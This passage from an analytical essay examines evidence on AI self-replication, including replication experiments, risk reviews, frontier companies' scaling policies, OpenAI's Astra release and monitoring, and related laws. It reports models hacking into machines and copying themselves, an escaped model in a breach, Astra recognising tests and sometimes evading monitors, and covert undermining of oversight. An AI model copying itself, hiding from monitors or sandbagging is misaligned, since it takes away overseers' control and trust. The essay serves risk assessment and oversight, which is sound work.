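or 59 percent. That doesn't mean there is a 41 percent chance that the model is dangerous, because a model can lack a skill even if the argument that it does is a bad one. It means that five premises which each look solid can still give rather weak support for the conclusion. Goemans and colleagues advise against attaching numbers to a real safety case, since nobody can yet estimate them reliably and they would suggest a rigour that doesn't exist. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument of this kind and explicitly makes no claim that it would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

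### No successes in 85 runs

GPT-5.1's 85 runs without a working copy, in Palisade's experiment, are about as clear a failure as the published record contains. If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 85 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁸⁵. Setting this to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/85) ≈ 0.035.

A model with a true success rate above about 3.5 percent would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of failing 85 times in a row. After 85 straight failures, statisticians would therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3.5 percent.

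A model that succeeded once in every hundred attempts would still have a 43 percent chance of failing all 85 runs. Someone who launched a thousand attempts with that model would expect about ten copies. To bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 1 percent, Palisade would have needed about 300 runs without a success, and for 0.1 percent about 3,000.

The 85 runs show that GPT-5.1 was unreliable at this task, but they don't show that it was incapable of it. How much the difference matters depends on the threat. A worm's spread depends mostly on reliability, because at a success rate of 3.5 percent each copy would need to attack about 29 such machines, on average, to produce one new copy. An unreliable model may be good enough for an attacker who needs only one copy and can keep trying.

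The limit of 3.5 percent also applies only to the conditions of the test. Air and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions, but every GPT-5.1 run used the same harness against the same target. If a quirk of that harness had stopped every attempt, the 85 runs would provide little more evidence about the model than one. The formula does not account for this possibility because it assumes that the runs are independent.

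GPT-5.4 came out four months after GPT-5.1 and succeeded in 12 of 36 runs. Its true success rate is probably between 20 and 50 percent, and even 20 percent is more than five times the limit for GPT-5.1. Air and colleagues ran the same procedure on both models, so better elicitation doesn't explain the change. An argument that the model lacked this ability may well have been correct for GPT-5.1 but would have been wrong for GPT-5.4.

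Even the models that made no copies often broke into the target. A model that completes the first half of a sequence and stalls in the second is closer to succeeding than one that can't begin, though both score zero. Anyone arguing that a model lacks a capability should therefore report how far it got as well as whether it finished.

### What a success shows

A single genuine success refutes the claim that a model can't do something, but no comparable result would prove that claim. Success is therefore the stronger kind of evidence on the narrow question of whether something is possible.

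A test that is easier than the real task can show that a model lacks a skill, but showing that a model could do real damage requires a test at least as hard as the real task. Palisade's targets suit the first purpose because they are badly secured and nobody is watching them. A model that can't copy itself onto one is unlikely to manage it on a well-defended machine. Success on Palisade's targets shows that one agent can carry out all the steps without help, but not that the copy would survive if an administrator noticed a busy processor and disconnected the machine.

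A false success can come from cheating or from an accidental hint in the test, but not from sandbagging. Strong elicitation also makes a success harder to attribute to the model alone, because the result partly reflects the skill of the people who built the harness, as with Guan and colleagues' worm.

A good set of tests would include some so easy that failing them is reassuring and others so hard that passing them is alarming. Results in the wide range between support neither conclusion, and the best current models fall in that range. They can break into hardened networks once they have a foothold, and models from early 2026 could already install a large model on a machine they had taken over. An argument that today's leading models are safe because they lack a necessary skill would therefore have to rest on their being unable to steal their own weights or stay hidden, the skills evaluators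 have tested least in public.

### Evidence for and against each part

The table sets out which results would move a reasonable person in either direction, and which ones shouldn't, however striking they sound.

| Part of the scenario | Would count for the threat | Would count against it | Would leave the question open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the weights | A model takes its own weights out of a realistic replica of its developer's systems, with the usual security running | Strongly elicited models keep failing against security weaker than the developer's own | A model escapes a sandbox; an agent downloads weights that are already public |
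| Gaining a computer | An agent finds and enters well-secured machines with suitable processors, starting from outside | Agents fail on easy targets, and also fail to rent a machine or to persuade someone to supply one | An agent exploits a planted flaw, or starts with a foothold; an agent fails at one route only |
| Starting a copy | The agent installs its own model, and the copy keeps working after the original stops | Agents fail on a machine that evaluators have made easy, using a harness that works for other models | The agent installs a different or smaller model, or the copy relies on a central server |
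| Surviving unnoticed | Copies last for weeks while an ordinary security team is looking for them | Ordinary teams remove copies faster than they multiply, including copies that try to hide | Copies last on a network without defenders; a team catches a worm that makes no attempt to hide |
| Inclination | A model copies itself during ordinary work, when nobody asked and the job didn't need it | Models with a real opportunity and a reason to copy don't, in many runs, with no sign that they suspect a test | A model refuses a direct request; a model makes copies as part of its job; a model behaves well in a test it recognised |

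One experiment can support one part of the threat and be inconclusive about others. Palisade's chain of copies from Canada to India was evidence that a model can start a copy of itself. It left open whether a model could gain access to a computer without help, because the researchers had planted the flaws and led each copy to its next target. The run ended too early to test whether the copies would survive.

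For someone worried about criminals using an open-weight model, only the three middle rows of the table matter. The evidence that a model can start a copy of itself is already fairly strong, and the evidence that it can gain a computer is getting stronger. Most of the remaining disagreement is about survival, where almost every published result belongs in the last column.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

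Anthropic has published several risk assessments that rely partly on what its models can't do. In a pilot assessment of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) was moderately confident that the model could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught, and that it had no consistent dangerous goals. The company didn't consider these two judgments sufficient on their own, so it also analyzed each of the most likely paths to harm separately.

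Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers ways misaligned models could cause catastrophic harm, including by taking their own weights and operating elsewhere, or through a lasting rogue deployment inside the company. Anthropic rated the risk "low" as of July 15, up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

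Much of the case rests on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. If they lack this ability, the fact that Anthropic has observed no plots is evidence that there are none. This is an unusual use of an inability argument, because it supports a conclusion about what the models are inclined to do as well as what they can do.

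Anthropic acknowledges that its argument could fail if covert capabilities are stronger than it believes, if abilities change suddenly as models grow, or if models recognise tests more often than it thinks. The argument also needs a separate claim that Anthropic's list of paths to harm is good enough. These points closely resemble the premises about sandbagging, later improvement and completeness.

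METR reviewed this part of the assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk had been low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

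The reviewers could consistently accept the conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it. They were giving a best guess, and for that it may be enough that the models probably weren't capable of causing a catastrophe. Ruling out misalignment would take positive evidence about the models' aims, which the reviewers didn't find.

Their agreement therefore depends on the argument most likely to weaken, which is that models have limited capabilities. Safeguards and alignment training can improve as models do, but this argument only gets weaker. If a model were much better at hiding, METR could lose its main reason for calling the risk low, even if Anthropic's safeguards hadn't changed. The judgement covers models that existed by mid-July, and it gives no reason to assume that the risk from later models is low.

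Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. This makes their criticism more credible. Their agreement that risk was low is less well supported, because they had little besides Anthropic's own account to base it on.

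Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a separate response, but its comments before publication led METR to make minor changes, mostly to wording and for clarity. Two earlier reviews had more visible effects. In March, METR (2026) objected to Anthropic's sabotage assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the evidence about its alignment. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's argument about AI automating research did not adequately support its conclusion. Both times, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public document.

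METR received much more information for a later review, which covered the August report's section on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It is somewhat reassuring that greater access didn't overturn the conclusion about risk, though this review concerned a different danger.

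Anthropic's searches for past incidents show why finding no incidents is limited evidence that none occurred. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which the company ran after a much smaller search in July missed a case. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This result is much better evidence than the July result that Anthropic's models had not broken into other outside systems. It is weaker evidence about covert behaviour, because the search looked for visible traces and one of Anthropic's own models reviewed the transcripts.

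Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are discussing audits of AI companies before the science is ready to support them. Companies seldom make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A narrow claim that a model cannot do a task comes closer than most to what Cotra wants. If a company names the model, task, harness and date, anyone with suitable access can refute the claim by getting the model to succeed. But publishing the full task and harness so that others can replicate the test could help the people it is meant to guard against, so most outsiders will have to rely on reviewers who can see the private evidence.

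## How results enter decisions about release

Companies that build the strongest models have published policies that tie test results to safeguards, usually through capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined a threshold as a preset level of ability at which a model poses meaningfully more risk under the existing safeguards. When a model reaches it, the company must strengthen those safeguards. A threshold is useful only if somebody can tell when a model has reached it and knows which safeguards to add. Companies have found both hard to specify ahead of time.

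OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, with stricter requirements at the higher one. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. If it reaches the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

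The burden of proof matters as much as where the threshold is set. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below each threshold, and if it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Under such a policy, a company needs to argue that each model it wants to release without stronger safeguards lacks the relevant capability, and that argument gets weaker as models pass more tests. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

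### How replication stopped being a trigger

Replication was one of the thresholds in the first version of Anthropic's (2023) policy, which named misuse and "autonomy and replication" as the two general sources of catastrophic risk. The policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are increasingly strict sets of safeguards. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it showed early signs of being able to replicate, which Anthropic defined as an overall success rate of 50 percent on a list of tasks. To guard against weak elicitation, Anthropic had to count what the model could do after further training costing up to 1 percent of the original training budget. Paul Christiano and the team behind the 2023 ARA pilot advised on the tests.

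If the model had crossed this threshold, Anthropic would have had to secure its weights so well that criminals were unlikely to steal them and even states could not do so cheaply. Experts would also have had to test the model intensively before deployment. Anthropic had committed to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready.

In October 2024 Anthropic turned its replication threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching it required more testing and faster preparation but did not automatically require ASL-3. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had included replication partly to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and later decided that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not require ASL-3.

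By 2025 the checkpoint had changed to the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic mentioned autonomous replication only in parentheses, as an example of other abilities that might deserve similar attention. Coding tasks are an imperfect substitute for replication tests because they don't show whether a model can obtain a computer or start a copy of itself on one.

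The February 2026 rewrite removed the checkpoint as well. The version that took effect in July has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None refers to replication. Anthropic's August risk report still covered models taking their own weights, but a high score on a replication test no longer triggers anything by itself.

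These changes probably had less practical effect than they appear to. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025, under rules aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). Those models therefore got much the same protection as they would have if tests had shown they could replicate themselves.

The purpose of that protection had changed, though. The 2023 policy listed a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use" as a risk to contain. The 2025 security standard addressed unauthorised access, theft and compromise by "malicious actors". Security built to stop human thieves will also hinder a model, but a model used inside the company already has access that a thief would have to gain.

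Anthropic's announcement of the 2026 rewrite doesn't mention replication and gives general reasons for the change. Models had approached thresholds without clearly crossing them, and evaluation science was too immature to determine whether they had. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards planned for higher levels alone. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it dropped the language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

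In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund worried that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also objected that the new system relies largely on the company's own reporting, and noted that Anthropic removed its references to cyber operations without explaining why. They became more positive after a closer look, because the old commitment had always had an escape clause and gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. They thought it better to admit real constraints than to keep a promise the company would not follow.

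The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical, and in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* examined how far Anthropic had broken its promises. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people should judge each change on its merits, without a strong presumption against change. That is reasonable for the details of a test but harder to accept for a promise to stop, which is valuable mainly because it is hard to revise when stopping would hurt the company.

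### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rules

OpenAI also demoted replication in April 2025, from part of a category called Model Autonomy to a research category. The company studies the risks in research categories and develops tests for them, but doesn't make release depend on the results. Release can depend only on risks that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm would be either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI judged that the threat model for replication was not yet mature enough, though replication might qualify later.

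OpenAI's research category covers a model that survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and gathers resources without using any ability that the framework already tracks. Hacking is a tracked ability, so an agent that broke into computers to copy itself would come under the cybersecurity thresholds, which do gate release. Release is not gated on whether an agent could get machines by earning money to rent them or by persuading people to supply them.

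OpenAI's reason is still a good one for survival, because nobody has published a measurement of how long copies would last against real defenders. It is weaker for copying, which several groups have now measured in closed networks.

Google DeepMind took a third approach in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The framework's levels for misalignment were exploratory. They marked the point at which a model could reason well enough about its goals to undermine human control if nobody took further precautions. The company set no explicit criteria for deciding whether that risk was acceptable.

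The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1, dates from April 2026. It merges misalignment with automated machine-learning research and adds a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. The critical levels in the merged part cover automated research, and no level specifically covers replication. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

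Tracking stealth is sensible because it is the part of the scenario with the least public evidence. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement.

| Policy | Status of replication | What a high score leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Threshold, at 50 percent success | ASL-3 safeguards, and a pause if they aren't ready |
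| Anthropic, May 2025 | Mentioned beside a checkpoint for coding ability | Nothing directly; reaching the checkpoint leads to more tests and stronger security |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Not among the thresholds | Nothing automatic; risk reports can discuss it |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Research category, unless the model hacks | Possible promotion to a category that gates release |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | No level of its own | Nothing specific to replication; stealth has a tracked level |

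### OpenAI's decision about Astra

Since OpenAI treats hacking as the gated part of the scenario, its decision about the model it released as GPT-6 Astra is the best worked example so far. A model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it satisfies either of two conditions:

- it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems and develop working exploits for them, without human help;
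- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

At this level, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified them at the time, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this on preliminary tests from the preceding days and on expert assessments. The company paused only those internal activities that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection for the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including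 in training and testing.

The Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, led to other pauses. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

The same announcement describes the new monitoring, in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. In the most serious cases, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

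Before the incident, OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not all training and testing in which models used tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained this by saying the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do. A capability threshold can't help much if the company applies its safeguards only after it recognises the capability.

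#### The evidence

On September 1, OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but it might have seen the answers during training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, a component of web browsers, that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version while producing far less text, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In separate tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

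These results are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit flaws in well-protected software. They are less conclusive about whether it can do so in "many" systems, as the threshold requires, because the published examples come from browsers and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge how far the ability would extend to other systems. It judged cautiously, and the UK AI Security Institute's later results on Zero Energy supported that judgement.

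#### The safeguards

OpenAI planned for two dangers, people misusing the model and the model taking harmful action of its own accord. Its safeguards bear on several parts of the replication scenario:

| Part of the scenario | Safeguards for Astra | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the weights | Encryption and tighter access controls for saved versions of the model | OpenAI's announcements give no results from an attempt by Astra to take them |
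| Hacking on a user's orders | Refusals, detectors for misuse, stricter limits for risky accounts, restricted access to the strongest abilities | Determined users can keep trying |
| Hacking without orders | Training to respect limits, and alignment tests that must be passed before internal use | Astra often recognises tests |
| Running unnoticed inside OpenAI | Monitoring of all use with tools, and staff who can stop the work | Astra can sometimes evade the monitors |

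On a set of prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it leaves 8.5 percent. If a user could make ten independent attempts with that chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59,

or 59 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, and a user who got past the refusals would still face OpenAI's other detectors. The calculation does show why OpenAI couldn't rely on refusals alone.

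The weakness in monitoring is more troubling, because monitoring is meant to catch what alignment training misses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists reduced monitorability among the most important facts about the launch. Astra evaded the monitors mainly when OpenAI told it to, but the case for release still depends more on Astra's good behaviour than it would have if the monitors had caught it.

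OpenAI also tested its safeguards retrospectively and believes that the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. That is plausible, but those safeguards were not active on the test runs that went wrong. More relevantly, OpenAI now requires safeguards for all internal use of Astra with tools. It also restricted internal access at first, before making Astra more widely available to its staff as a coding agent.

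#### The conditions of release

OpenAI released Astra on September 3 but did not make all its abilities available to everyone. A small group of testers got access for advanced cybersecurity work, and wider access for defenders was to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, automatic monitors can interrupt a task that looks unauthorised. Users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may then have to review the action before continuing, while tasks running through OpenAI's developer interface stop.

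OpenAI acknowledged that these restrictions would block some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to fix their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It also warned that the monitors might interrupt harmless tasks unrelated to security, particularly long ones.

Whether OpenAI kept to its own rule is debatable. It restarted the large training run on August 28, after putting new requirements in place, and declared the threshold met four days later. A generous reading is that it specified the safeguards before resuming, as the framework required. A stricter one is that it kept developing a model that might be Critical, at a smaller scale, while still working out what the Critical standard should be. The framework called for work on safeguards to start once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal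 decision, and required extra safeguards during development for any model forecast to become Critical. OpenAI's steps in August broadly fit those instructions. The requirement to halt applies when a model reaches the threshold, so the stricter reading depends on treating Astra as Critical before OpenAI had decided it was.

OpenAI promised in August to revise the framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as at release. It doesn't appear to have published the revision by early December. The announcements about Astra therefore give the fullest public account of what a Critical model requires, but they describe a single decision and don't commit OpenAI to making later ones the same way.

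At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do about a model, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a policy organisation, acknowledged that OpenAI had been unusually open, including about facts against its own interest. But it objected that OpenAI both sets the "Critical" threshold and assesses whether its models reach it. The British government's tests partly address this objection for Astra's hacking ability, but they don't show whether the safeguards are sufficient, which was the harder part of the decision.

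### Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview

Anthropic had been more restrictive five months earlier, although it had fewer written rules. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and gave access to selected organisations instead. Its policy did not require this, because the February rewrite had removed cyber operations without adding a cyber threshold. A revision that took effect on April 2 clarified that Anthropic could pause development whenever it thought that appropriate, even if the policy did not require it.

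OpenAI found that Astra had crossed its threshold and released the model with limits, while Anthropic, which had no threshold, held its model back. A formal threshold evidently doesn't guarantee a stricter outcome.

Withholding a whole model protects the public even if users could bypass its refusals with the right prompts, because most people can't access it. But it also denies them all the model's harmless uses. Releasing a model with its most dangerous abilities restricted keeps those uses available, but protects the public only as long as the restrictions work.

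A threshold's main advantage is that outsiders can hold the company to it. Anyone could compare OpenAI's September announcement with the rule it had published the year before and see where the two fit badly. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview this way, because Anthropic had not said in advance how good at hacking a model must be for the company to withhold it. Anthropic could have released the model to everyone without breaking any of its own rules about hacking.

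Neither company based its decision on a replication test. Both were worried about hacking, and any protection against self-copying was a side effect. Such protection works only when copying depends on a break-in, so it would not stop an agent that rents computers legitimately.

### What laws and public commitments require

Governments have begun to require safety policies of this kind, though not particular thresholds for replication. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, which covers the most capable models, requires companies always to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and similar threats. The code also lists self-replication among the capabilities that can contribute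 to such risks. Each company must set its own criteria for acceptable risk, apply them before putting the model on the market, and report its reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars in damage from a single incident. The framework must cover risks from models that the company uses only internally. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of those risks and report critical safety incidents.

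Under the incident rules, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A copy that ran quietly on a stranger's server for a month without hurting anyone might meet neither description, although evaluators would learn a great deal from it.

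SB 53 also makes the wording of company policies more important, because a developer has to follow the framework it publishes. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. Removing replication from its Responsible Scaling Policy therefore did not by itself change what the law requires of the company.

The newest national commitments in the United States are voluntary. Reuters reported in September 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed under a White House accord that month to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Auditors could check whether a company's monitoring works as described, which outsiders have had great difficulty judging. Their usefulness for this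 scenario will depend on whether the standards cover control of the model's weights and of AI agents used inside the company.

None of these measures requires a government to approve a model before release. They make companies explain their decisions and, in California, follow their published frameworks. Companies still largely decide which capabilities should stop a release.

### The open-weight objection

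One objection to all these rules is that holding back one company's model does little good once anybody can download another that is nearly as capable. Substantial evidence supports this objection, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by only a few months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, was the open-weight model that matched Claude Mythos 5 in the British tests. If Mythos 5 hacks at least as well as Mythos Preview did, Anthropic's decision in April kept that level of ability out of general circulation for about six months.

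Six months can still be valuable. Suppose that defenders with early access need D months to fix the flaws that a new model could find, and that an open-weight model of similar ability arrives after L months. Gating the first model then leaves attackers a window of

D − L

months, where releasing it to everyone at once would have left them D. If D is nine and L is six (D is invented), the window shrinks from nine months to three. The benefit depends on defenders using the time, so restricting a model without giving them access would waste much of it. This is the best argument for programmes such as Daybreak Blue.

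The objection also applies mainly to safeguards against criminals, who can switch to whichever model is available. It applies much less to safeguards against a model going rogue inside the company that built it. An open-weight model in Beijing doesn't make it any safer for OpenAI to leave its own agents unmonitored, or for Anthropic to leave its weights poorly protected. OpenAI's most expensive new measures, the monitoring and isolation of its internal work, are safeguards against a rogue model.

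Company policies have become more open to the argument that a model adds little to the risk other models already pose. In 2023 Anthropic measured risk against a world without other advanced AI, explaining that catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make such risk from its own acceptable. Its current policy allows it to argue that its models add little to an existing risk, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must then approve the decision. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. If it has a clear lead in highly capable models, it commits to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

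OpenAI can likewise lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker protections. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. This condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it only slows one down. Two companies following it couldn't drive each other's safeguards down, but both could still lower theirs a long way, to slightly above those of a careless third company.

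A more direct response is to make the open-weight models less dangerous. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and The Next Web reported in October that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over its predecessor, which had scored 33 percent.

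Even this modest reduction could matter in a long attack. If an attack required five tasks like those in the test, each succeeding independently, the chance of completing all five would drop from about 61 to 35 percent. The drop would be much smaller for an attacker who could retry failed steps.

Filtering training data is especially useful for open-weight models because it changes the model itself. Monitoring and account restrictions no longer apply once somebody runs the weights on their own computer, and users can often train refusals away. They can also train the model on the material its developer left out, though this takes more effort and skill. OpenAI's framework therefore suggests that evaluators train a model further before judging it if the company plans to release the weights. The 81 percent that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored as released is a minimum for what a determined group could achieve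 with it.

This kind of filtering would also do little about the later stages of replication. Moving a large file, installing software and starting a model on a new machine are ordinary system administration, which developers want their models to be good at. Open-weight models were weak at copying in Palisade's experiment, but they will probably get better at it as they improve at legitimate work. A developer that wanted to keep an open-weight model from replicating would have to rely on limiting its ability to break into other machines, or else not publish the weights.
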